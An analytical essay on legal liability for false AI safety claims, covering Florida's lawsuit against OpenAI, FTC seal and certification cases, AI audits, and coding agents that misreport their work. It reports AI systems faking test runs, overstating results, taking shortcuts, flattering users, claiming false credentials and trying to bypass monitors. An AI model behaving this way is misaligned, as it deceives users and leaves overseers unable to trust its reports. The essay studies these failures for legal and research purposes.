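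Florida's complaint against OpenAI opens with a screenshot of the company's page for parents, according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The page carries the words "Built with safety in mind", and the complaint's first paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." The state also cites statements about OpenAI's mission and about teenagers, advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm, posts that encourage people to use it for their healthcare, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It objects that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

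Against these statements the state sets three kinds of evidence, all of it so far only alleged.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, had researchers pose as teenagers. According to the complaint, ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The group classified more than half of about 1,200 responses as dangerous. Its method resembles the FTC's undercover purchases from Restoro, since the researchers decided in advance what a safe answer would look like and then checked what a customer received. They chose prompts that were likely to produce dangerous responses, so the result is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The test is still relevant to a claim of "safe by default", because troubled teenagers ask such questions and a parent would expect the protections to work then.

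The complaint describes the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked with ChatGPT at length, and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The state says that minutes before the shooting, the gunman asked ChatGPT how his gun worked. Many of these accounts come from other people's lawsuits or from news reports, so a court would need to see the conversations. If accurate, the accounts show that the protections failed badly in particular cases, but not how often such failures happen or whether the chatbot caused what followed.

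Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day, and cut safety testing from months to one week. It says Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. An employee reportedly complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later said the process had been "squeezed".

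The third kind of claim is most like those in the scan cases because emails, calendars and test logs could show whether it is true. Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". It is less clear which public statement contained that promise. The best candidate may be OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published policy that the state says required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. Few parents have read it, so Florida might have trouble showing that it influenced their choices.

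More weeks of testing for catastrophic risks also might not have revealed a different kind of harm, a chatbot that was too eager to agree with its users. OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but it was describing an update from April 2025, almost a year after the launch.

Another allegation has a similar strength and weakness. OpenAI promised a team working on the control of very advanced AI 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the date of the announcement, spread over four years. Florida alleges that the team received 1% to 2%. Usage records could show almost exactly how much the team received, but the comparison with the promise would depend on how a court read its wording. And a customer paying for help with a spreadsheet probably never heard of the promise.

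### What the state has to prove

The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Two bear most directly on false assurances. In Count III, for deceptive practices, the state alleges that OpenAI and Altman falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe, can carry out complex tasks and undergoes adequate testing, and that they failed to warn of its dangers. In Count IX, for fraudulent misrepresentation, the state accuses only the OpenAI companies and focuses on teenagers. It alleges that families relied on the assurance of safety and that minors harmed themselves as a result.

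Fraud is harder to prove than a deceptive practice because it normally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false. The state alleges in Count IX that OpenAI "has known, or should have known", so OpenAI could argue that carelessness is not fraud. Under the deceptive practices law, the state only has to show that the statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment.

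In Count III, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI's assurances were false and misleading, but does not separately allege, as the FTC did against Restoro, that the company lacked evidence for them. Florida may therefore have to convince a jury that ChatGPT is unsafe, although there is no agreed test for that. It could also have asked what evidence OpenAI had when it told parents that ChatGPT helped keep teenagers safe.

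When Florida sued OpenAI, the company denied enabling violence and pointed to its safety measures, The Daily Record reported. OpenAI's first move in court was to transfer the case to federal court on July 2, using a count that relies on a federal law protecting children's data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida called the move "preposterous". A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September because she lacked jurisdiction, as Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. She did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

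OpenAI has given a fuller defense in three private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it argues that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a "product." Neither argument would help much against Count III, because Florida's deceptive practices law covers services as well as goods, and a false advertisement can be deceptive even if nobody commits a crime.

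Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction on September 28. The state wants to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, keep minors off the chatbot, and block new models that lack independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". No court appears to have ruled on the request or on any of the deception claims as of early December 2026.

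Much of the new evidence in Florida's motion concerns AI agents. It includes a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health site. The state also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved, for example by trying to bypass monitors. Walker and Lotz note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026) that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

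These incidents are serious, but they are weak evidence for the deception claims. A parent who reads that ChatGPT helps keep teens safe is thinking about what the chatbot will tell a child, and is unlikely to read that statement as a promise that OpenAI's research agents won't break into another company's computers. The incidents would be much better evidence against a claim that OpenAI keeps its agents under control.

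### Would stricter rules make companies say less?

If companies can call their models safe without evidence, careless companies will do so as readily as careful ones, and buyers won't be able to tell them apart. A company that spends millions on testing then gains no advantage from it, at least in its advertising. Requiring evidence would make the claim harder to fake. The privacy group EPIC, which praised Florida's lawsuit, argues that consumer protection law already applies to AI and that "No law has an AI exemption".

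The opposing argument is that companies will respond by publishing less, and Florida's complaint gives it some support. In a 2023 technical report, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 might respond to unsafe requests with "advice on committing crimes". Florida quotes the warning as proof that the company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. It similarly uses OpenAI's admission about the overly supportive update. In the September motion, the state cites OpenAI's accounts of how its agents escaped their restraints and argues that the company has publicly endorsed the kind of restrictions the state is seeking.

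A lawyer at another AI company might read those filings and advise the safety team to write less down, which could leave outside researchers with less information. They learned about test recognition partly because developers published unflattering results about their own models. Developers published most of those results voluntarily, although some laws now require companies to publish safety plans. Nobody appears to have measured whether lawsuits have made AI companies write less down, so for now this is a prediction.

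Staying silent about a danger would not completely protect a company. Florida also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn, and a company that hid a known danger while advertising safety would look worse in court than one that had disclosed it. Disclosure can also be a defense if the warning appears where customers will see it. OpenAI put its warning about GPT-4 in a technical report, not in the advertisements that carried its assurances.

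Congress faced a related problem in 1998, when companies were reluctant to discuss whether their computers would work in the year 2000. It passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited how private plaintiffs could use companies' statements about readiness in court and protected companies that made honest mistakes. The Act did not restrict government enforcement. Lawmakers could similarly protect technical reports about AI safety, and could extend that protection to state lawsuits like Florida's, without protecting advertisements.

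The legal theory enforcers choose also affects which companies are easier to pursue. For example, one company might run 10,000 safety tests and publish the 12 failures it found, while a competitor runs no tests, and both advertise their chatbots as safe. An enforcer trying to prove the claim false would find its best evidence in the first company's report and have almost none against the competitor. If the enforcer instead asked what evidence each company had for its claim, the competitor would be the easier target, and the first company could use its report in its defense.

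## What if the claim is that someone outside the company tested the product?

Buyers have reason to doubt a company that tests its own product, so some companies hire an outsider and advertise the outsider's work. Suppose the mushroom company puts "Independently audited for safety" on its shop page. This claim is mainly about what people did. It contains four statements that an investigator can check separately, even if experts never agree on how safe the app is.

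| What buyers would understand | Records that could prove it |
|---|---|
| An audit took place | The contract, the report, and the auditor's test logs with their dates |
| The auditor was independent | Invoices, any other business between the two companies, and any right to edit the report |
| The audit covered the safety of the app now on sale | The agreed scope, the list of tests and the version number |
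| The app did well | The full report, including any results the company left out of its advertising |

A claim that an independent auditor tested the app can be true in some respects and false in others. If the auditor examined only how the app stores customers' photographs, an audit did take place, but not the kind a forager would expect. Companies usually pay their own auditors, so a fee doesn't make "independent" false, though a bonus for a favorable report probably would. If the company says the audit *found* the app safe, it is making an establishment claim and must have a report that supports it.

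The FTC has dealt with similar claims for years, in cases about the seals and certificates that companies display on their websites. These cases are closer to AI audits than the scareware cases are, in that a false seal reassures people who ought to be careful, whereas Restoro's customers paid because of a false warning.

### Seals for websites that had failed the check

From about October 2005, the Atlanta company ControlScan offered seals that online shops could display to show that they protected customers' data. A shopper who clicked on a seal saw a pop-up about ControlScan's checks. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) alleged that ControlScan had often checked little or nothing.

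| Seal | What ControlScan told shoppers | What it had often done, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | Their personal information was safe with the site | Checked the business's address, ownership and domain registration |
| Privacy Protected | It had reviewed the site's privacy statement and practices | Checked that the site had posted a privacy policy |
| Privacy Reviewed | It had reviewed the site's privacy policy | Given the seal to sites that had not posted a policy |
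| Registered Member | The site was working toward the payment card industry's security standards | Scanned the site and found an actual or potential severe weakness |

ControlScan gave its Registered Member seal to shops whose scan results had disqualified them from a better seal, Verified Secure, and let them keep it indefinitely without finding out whether they had fixed anything. A shopper who knew this would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. An investigator could have exposed the practice by setting up a shop with a known security hole and applying for a seal, the reverse of the clean-computer test.

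Each seal also displayed the current date, usually beside the word "verified". This suggested that ControlScan reviewed the sites daily, but it scanned some only once a week and never rechecked others.

The settlement barred ControlScan from misrepresenting how it verified sites and how often. ControlScan also had to tell the shops about the case and require them to take the seals down. According to the FTC (2010), the judgment was for $750,000, but the agency suspended it because the company couldn't pay. ControlScan's founder, Richard Stanton, gave up $102,000 in a separate settlement.

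### A certifier that skipped some of its reviews

TRUSTe, which certified companies' privacy practices, did much more checking than ControlScan. It scanned clients' websites, interviewed the clients and reviewed their documents. It told consumers that every company with a seal had to be recertified each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped this annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

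TRUSTe said in its defense that it had missed fewer than 10% of its reviews, according to The New York Times' *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). If so, more than 10,000 reviews were due, and TRUSTe's record was far better than ControlScan's. But TRUSTe had said it reviewed every company, and a consumer looking at a seal couldn't tell whether it had missed that company's review.

TRUSTe settled in November 2014 without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's final order, it paid $200,000 and must not misrepresent how or how often it reviews companies, or its independence. The order lasts until at least 2035. For ten years, TRUSTe also had to explain in a sworn annual statement how it assessed companies in its children's privacy program. Inside Privacy's *FTC alleges TRUSTe's certified privacy seals misled consumers* points out that the order did not address the companies that had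 displayed the seals.

### Certificates that companies never had

The simplest cases involved the EU-US Privacy Shield, a framework that let companies legally transfer personal data from Europe to the United States. Companies applied to the US Department of Commerce, and members had to verify every year that their published privacy policies were accurate. A company that claimed to participate was telling customers that it had completed this process and was following the rules.

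Some companies had only started the certification process. SecurTest, a background screening company, began an application and then claimed on its website to be a participant, according to the FTC. Infosecurity Magazine's *Companies Making False Privacy Claims Settle with FTC* reports that a maker of facial recognition software and two other companies also never completed their applications. EmpiriStat, a statistics company, obtained certification but let it lapse in 2018. The FTC alleged that it continued to claim participation and had skipped the annual check of its own policy. The FTC (2020) finalized settlements with four more companies, two of which had also let their certifications lapse.

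The orders forbid these companies to misrepresent their participation in Privacy Shield or in other privacy and security programs, including those run by governments and industry bodies. The FTC only had to show that a company's certification was missing or out of date, not that the company had mishandled customers' data. That is about as easy as proving that a computer has no virus. The FTC could use the same approach against an AI company that claimed a certificate it never received.

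### When is the certifier liable?

A certifier is liable if it misdescribes its own checks. The FTC's commissioners unanimously supported charging TRUSTe with this, but they split over a second charge, which concerned a false statement on the websites of TRUSTe's clients.

TRUSTe began as a nonprofit and required its clients to say so in their privacy policies. It became a for-profit company in July 2008 and asked clients to update that statement, but for five years it kept recertifying companies whose policies still called it a nonprofit. The FTC charged TRUSTe with giving those companies the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, the same charge it later brought against Cox's suppliers.

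In the *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* (2014), the majority argued that TRUSTe had put its stamp of approval on a statement it knew to be false. TRUSTe could have refused to recertify the companies making that statement until they corrected it.

In *Partial Dissent of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen (2014) answered that a supplier is liable on this theory only if it itself makes a misrepresentation. She contrasted TRUSTe with a publisher that sold retailers Salvador Dalí prints with forged signatures. The signatures were false when the publisher supplied them, but TRUSTe's sentence was true when TRUSTe supplied it. In her view, TRUSTe had at most helped its clients deceive people, and a 1994 Supreme Court decision may prevent the FTC from suing anyone merely for helping.

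The majority had the better argument on these facts, because reading clients' privacy policies was TRUSTe's job. But TRUSTe settled, so no court chose between the two views. The choice would matter if, for example, an auditor wrote an accurate report on a chatbot in March and the developer was still quoting it in December after replacing the model. The auditor would probably not be liable under Ohlhausen's reasoning, but might be under the majority's if it had renewed its approval knowing that the quotation was out of date.

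The company that displays a seal can be liable too, even if the certifier fooled it, because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. An online shop that trusted ControlScan and displayed its seal still told visitors something untrue. But in both seal cases the FTC pursued the certifier, whose seals had put false statements on many websites.

### Reports that may have come before the audit

In March 2026 an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sold AI-powered compliance software, of producing fake audits. Delve helped companies obtain security reports such as SOC 2, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company protects its customers' data. In *Delve*, the group alleged that the start-up gave customers invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and that audit firms approved the results without checking them.

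DeepDelver, which describes its members as former customers, based its account on leaked material. It alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors, and that drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

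Templates are a reasonable explanation for identical descriptions of how an auditor works, but not for a conclusion written before the auditor had seen any evidence. A report with such a conclusion would resemble Restoro's scan, because the result would not depend on the company examined. The drafts' dates could show whether the conclusion came before the evidence. So far the allegations come from anonymous accusers, and the FTC does not appear to have brought a case.

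IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if Delve's certifications are flawed, liability may also fall on the customers that relied on them. Some of those customers would have a better excuse than others, because a small firm may not know whether an auditor tested its servers properly, but it does know whether its own board met.

### HireVue's account of its audit

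HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. In January 2021, the company announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The announcement quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021).

ORCAA did write that, but HireVue also called the product ORCAA had examined "a representative use case". ORCAA had written in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". It had examined only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, not the custom ones that HireVue built for individual employers, which might, for example, predict an applicant's future sales.

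Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. He argued that the audit had left out the assessments that most worried critics, including those that used facial analysis. Readers could not easily check this. They had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, and Engler had to promise not to share it.

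The audit was useful in some ways. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, so the one it chose was not necessarily flattering. The audit also prompted HireVue to look at the roughly 5% of videos that its software set aside for a person to score. That share differed between ethnic groups, mainly because of very short answers such as "I don't know", and HireVue changed how it handled those answers.

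However, ORCAA did not analyze HireVue's data or test its models itself, according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, also by Engler. ORCAA described the process as "an extended conversation" with HireVue's staff and outside groups. It took HireVue's word on which improvements the company had completed. Security was not ORCAA's field, so it also accepted HireVue's assurances about data security, which rested partly on a SOC 2 report. An audit can therefore rely on another audit that the auditor has not checked.

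The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the announcement. If it had, the word "representative" would have been a better target than the quotation, because HireVue's own auditor had contradicted that word in writing. An employer thinking of buying a custom assessment would probably have cared whether it was accurate.

### What "audited" can leave out

The Brookings paper compares HireVue's audit with one of Pymetrics, another maker of hiring software. Researchers at Northeastern University examined seven Pymetrics models, some chosen at random, and had access to data and source code. They did not tell the company beforehand what they would examine. They received their payment as a grant before delivering the results and kept the right to publish. Both companies could truthfully say an outsider had audited their software for bias, although the audits differed in most other ways.

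Financial auditors follow shared standards that limit how much they can leave out, and they can be sued if they negligently miss a fraud. Engler found no equivalent for audits of algorithms. He wrote that under a clear standard, the HireVue exercise might count only as a "case study or review". HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) includes the blunter description "a consulting gig".

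Engler also worries that auditors who depend on their clients for income will go easy on them. That is a real risk, although AppEsteem did warn Reimage about its call center while working for the company. The auditor's contract also matters, because a critical report is of little use to buyers if the client can keep it private.

Outside testers of the leading AI models face similar constraints. In August 2025 the nonprofit METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which it had carried out before the model's release under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and METR relied partly on OpenAI's own answers about how the company had trained the model. These conditions don't make the findings wrong, and METR disclosed them. But if a developer called such work "independent testing" without explaining the conditions, buyers would probably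 assume the tester had more freedom.

The seal cases are less helpful here because they involved more specific claims. The FTC could compare ControlScan's checks with the claims in its pop-ups, and TRUSTe's checks with its published requirements. If an AI company writes only "independently audited", the agency has no equally specific claim to compare with the auditor's work.

The FTC could still argue that the claim is a half-truth. If the mushroom company's auditor examined only how the app stores photographs, the word "audited" beside a picture of a family meal would mislead buyers about the risk of poisoning. The agency would have a harder case if the auditor had tested the app on 20 poisonous species when an expert would have wanted 200. Buyers probably have no number in mind, and no professional standard sets one.

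### Old audits of new models

TRUSTe's annual reviews were supposed to catch changes, such as a client starting to use personal data in new ways. AI products can change much more often. A developer may replace the model, retrain it or rewrite its instructions several times a year, and the customer may see no difference on the screen.

ORCAA audited HireVue's product in April and May 2020, but the product had changed by the time HireVue announced the audit. When ORCAA wrote its report in December, HireVue had already started scoring short answers by algorithm and upgraded the language components of its models. These changes may well have been improvements, but ORCAA had not independently checked them.

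An update that improves a product overall can make it more dangerous. Suppose an auditor tests version 3 of the mushroom app on 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show death caps, a deadly species. The app gets 950 right, including 49 of the death caps. Version 4 gets 960 right, but only 42 of the death caps. The company could truthfully advertise that its app had become more accurate, although it now misidentifies eight of the 50 death caps instead of one. If the company continued to display "Independently audited for safety", it would be relying on a test of version 3, which was safer.

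The Privacy Shield cases offer some help with this problem, because the FTC treated EmpiriStat's claim as true until its certification lapsed and false afterwards. But an AI audit, unlike a Privacy Shield certification, usually has no renewal date. The FTC would have to show that an update changed the product enough to make the old result misleading, which might mean repeating the audit on the new version. That would be easy for an app that identifies mushrooms but much harder for a general chatbot.

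A developer can avoid most of this dispute if its advertisement names the auditor, the version, the date and the subject of the tests. "An outside laboratory tested version 3 on 200 poisonous species in March" would remain true after an update. The company would also need to say clearly that customers now use version 4, since many would otherwise assume the laboratory had tested the version on their phones.

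## Is an AI system's false report of its own work like a fake scan?

Advertisements and audits describe an AI product before anyone uses it, but the product may also misreport its own work afterwards. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to fix a payroll program. The agent edits two files and reports that all 48 tests pass, but it never ran them.

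Restoro's scan reported faults and the agent reports none, but both describe a check that didn't take place. The agent's report is a process claim, and it is easy to verify because the agent's software normally logs every command, so the log shows whether the agent ran the tests. Few customers read the log, since they use an agent to avoid that kind of work. A user who reads that a chatbot "checked" a source may have no log to look at.

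### How often it happens

In April 2025, the nonprofit research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run computer code when it had no means of doing so. In one conversation, o3 claimed to have used a 2021 MacBook Pro. In another, it gave a large number and said it had tested the number and found it to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake. Transluce was looking for such claims, so its examples don't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

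OpenAI published deception rates for its models when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In conversations chosen to represent real ChatGPT use, it found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. It also removed the charts from a set of questions about charts. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This is like testing a scanner on a clean computer, because any confident answer about a missing chart has to be invented.

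In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared a sample of 435 reports that agents had written for real developers with records of the agents' work. They found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. Some of these claims went further than the evidence but may have been true, so 37% is not the share of reports that contained a falsehood.

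Most of the errors were also unlike a fake scan. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from conversations in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had backed down. In 235 of them (69%), the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Only 13 claims (4%) misstated which actions the agent had taken, and another 21 (6%) misreported the result of a check. Invented checks may be more common than they were in this sample, because a user whose program happens to work may never learn that the agent didn't test it, and so have no reason to challenge the agent.

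*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the coding agents' own records contradicted. All nine claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program without ever having run its final version, which is much like displaying an audit of version 3 beside version 4. In another part of the benchmark, logs contradicted at least one of the finished agents' claims about their own work in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a result.

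*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found fewer problems. It tested 14 coding-agent setups on small jobs with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs each, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI twice took the shortcut and reported the job as done, while most setups never did. Twelve runs is a small sample, though, and a setup that cheated a fifth of the time would still have about a 7% chance of finishing all 12 honestly.

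These results show that false reports still occur in 2026, including with recent models. They cannot be combined into a single rate because the researchers counted different things, and a long report has more chances to contain an error than a short one.

### Why four purchases would not be enough

Restoro's scan reported faults on all four of the FTC's purchases. Suppose a coding agent falsely reports a test run in 5% of its jobs, and that the errors are independent. An investigator who gave it four jobs would have an 81% chance of seeing no false reports, and would need to give it 59 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A business that gives the agent 100 jobs a month is almost certain to receive at least one false report each month.

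The false reports may also do more damage because the system's other reports are true. A customer who has received dozens of accurate reports has good reason to stop checking them.

The company can find the problem much more easily if it keeps its customers' logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses the AI model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. A company could run a similar detector on a sample of its own logs to estimate how often its product misreports its work.

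### Is the output the company's own statement?

The FTC treated the results on Restoro's screen as statements by the companies that sold the scan. When an AI system generates "all 48 tests pass" for the payroll customer, nobody at the AI company has written that sentence, so a court would first have to decide whether it is the company's representation.

The simplest answer is yes, because the company's own product gives the false report to the company's customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A court in Munich took a similar view of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to the technology blog Techdirt,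 the court temporarily barred Google from spreading the claims and held it directly responsible because the summaries were its own content rather than a list of links.

Neither decision interprets Section 5, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has reasoned similarly. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that in September 2026 Ferguson criticized companies for describing AI agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability. He compared an agent to a tool that does what it is told. The comparison fits an agent that follows an instruction to break into a computer better than one that invents a test result without being told to.

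The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held in August 2026 that when an AI agent enters a computer system, the federal hacking law treats a person as the one entering it. Techdirt notes that it is difficult to work out which person. It is also difficult to work out who is responsible for an AI system's false reports, because many coding tools run on another company's model. The company that sells the tool deals with the customer, as Office Depot did, but the model's developer might still be liable as a supplier if it knew about the false reports.

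If every output is the company's statement and intent doesn't matter, a single invented test result could violate Section 5. Under the FTC's draft statement on AI accuracy, however, errors caused by technical limits would not in themselves be violations. Sayyed, who criticizes much of the draft, would keep and expand this exemption. Consumer Finance Monitor contrasts the exemption with a 2023 warning from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that a bank's chatbot may break the law if it gives wrong information when the law requires accuracy.

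The question is much easier when the company wrote the words itself. If a coding tool displays a green check mark and "Tests passed" at the end of every job, whether or not any tests ran, the result is fixed in advance, as Restoro's was. An exemption for technical errors would not protect the company, because the software is doing what its programmers designed it to do.

A second answer is that the company makes a representation when it advertises the product as reliable, not when the product generates output. This answer is closest to what the FTC has done so far. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) observes that the agency's AI cases concerned companies' claims about their AI. The Workado case fits this pattern.

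This approach works well when the advertisement is specific. LexisNexis, which sells legal research services, promoted its AI tool as providing "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. Stanford University researchers tested it and tools from its competitor Thomson Reuters, and found that each gave false or poorly supported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. LexisNexis could respond that it had promised only that the linked cases exist, not that they support the tool's answer. A court could settle that dispute with ordinary advertising law, without deciding who "said" each citation. The draft's exemption for technical errors does not cover false advertising about them.

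But a company that makes no specific claims in its advertising could avoid liability, even if its product reports made-up test results every day. The programmer with the payroll problem relied on the product's report and may never have seen an advertisement.

The third answer is that the company deceives customers by not disclosing a known failure rate. Suppose the company knows that 5% of its agent's reports of test runs are false but presents them all with the same confidence. Its silence misleads customers, because they assume that a reported test was actually run. The company could be liable even if it never meant to mislead anyone.

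This third approach fits repeated false reports best because it doesn't punish a company for one isolated error or depend on finding a slogan. However, no court appears to have applied Section 5 this way.

### Do "can make mistakes" notices help?

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is true, and it has helped at least one company in court. In 2023, a journalist using ChatGPT received a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had shown the journalist warnings about its limits and he had soon found out that the claim was wrong.

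Section 5 of the FTC Act sets a stricter standard for disclosures. Under the FTC's draft policy statement, showing a disclosure once and then moving it to the fine print is unlikely to be enough, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). The draft applies this standard to deliberate steering, but the standard comes from the FTC's general law on disclaimers.

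A general warning probably wouldn't change what the payroll customer believes. People who read that an agent can make mistakes will expect some bad code, but they are less likely to expect it to report work it never did. Advice to check the agent's work is also hard to follow when the agent has falsely reported that the checking is done. The customer would have to rerun all 48 tests, which is the work the agent was supposed to do.

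A more useful notice would appear beside the report, for example "No test run found in the log". Customers could then see which reports lacked evidence, so the company would no longer need to warn them about a general failure rate.

### Is the output protected speech?

The best-known American ruling on chatbot output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, decided by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with AI characters. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, partly under the deceptive practices law that Florida later used against OpenAI.

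The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all the plaintiff's claims. The court allowed them to rely on their users' right to receive speech, but wrote that it was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) express anything. The court also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody v. NetChoice* about whether any person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to such a model.

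The ruling was preliminary. The court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) cites the Supreme Court's video game decision to argue that constitutional protection does not vary when a new medium appears, and says the FTC ignores this in its draft.

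Fentonmiller's argument concerns companies that shape a chatbot's answers as an editor might, and it is less convincing for a false test report. To claim the report as its own expression, the company would have to say it chose the message, which conflicts with its other defense, that the error was a technical accident. Relying on users' rights is no easier, because few programmers want invented test results. Even if the report is speech, the government can still punish fraud, and a seller's false account of its work for a customer is a familiar kind of fraud.

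### Does Section 230 protect the company?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It does not protect a company that helped create the information. If a chatbot repeats a false claim from a web page, its maker can at least argue that the claim came from the page, but nobody else provided the agent's statement that it ran the payroll tests.

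Courts have rejected the Section 230 defense in FTC cases before. In 2009 a federal appeals court denied that protection to Accusearch, a company whose website sold people's private telephone records, because it had helped develop the unlawful content.

A newer ruling may weaken the defense further. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in a social media case that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt objects that the law's main benefit was to end baseless cases as early as possible. An AI company that can't end a case early may have to hand over its logs and test results, which would be the best evidence of how often its product gives false reports.

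### Chatbots that claim to be licensed therapists

Some Character.AI characters had labels such as "Psychologist" or "Therapist", and Sewell talked to one described as a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioral therapy). Garcia also alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that she had described deceptive conduct in enough detail. It attributed this conduct to the defendants because they had allegedly developed, distributed and promoted the characters.

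Garcia's deception claim went ahead because her son had allegedly believed the characters were real. She never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist character was licensed. She had to allege what he believed because private plaintiffs under the Florida law must show that the deception harmed them, which the FTC would not have to do.

A chatbot's claim to hold a license is more like a fake scan than most false test reports are. A coding agent that says it ran the tests may really have run them, but a chatbot is never a licensed therapist, so its claim to be one is false in every conversation. An investigator could ask the chatbot about its qualifications and compare the answer with the state's register, without needing to measure an error rate.

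Character.AI's best defense may be that users wrote some of its characters' names and descriptions, because Section 230 could protect it against claims about that text. The defense is weaker when a character says during a conversation that it has a license, because Character.AI's own model generates those words. Character.AI also displayed a notice that everything its characters say is made up, but a character contradicts that notice if it insists it is real when a user asks.

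Officials have mostly responded with investigations. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating Character.AI and Meta over chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed professionals and invented qualifications. The next month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, with a focus on children. The FTC issued these orders for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have sued a company over a chatbot's claim to be licensed.

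### When does a known error become deception?

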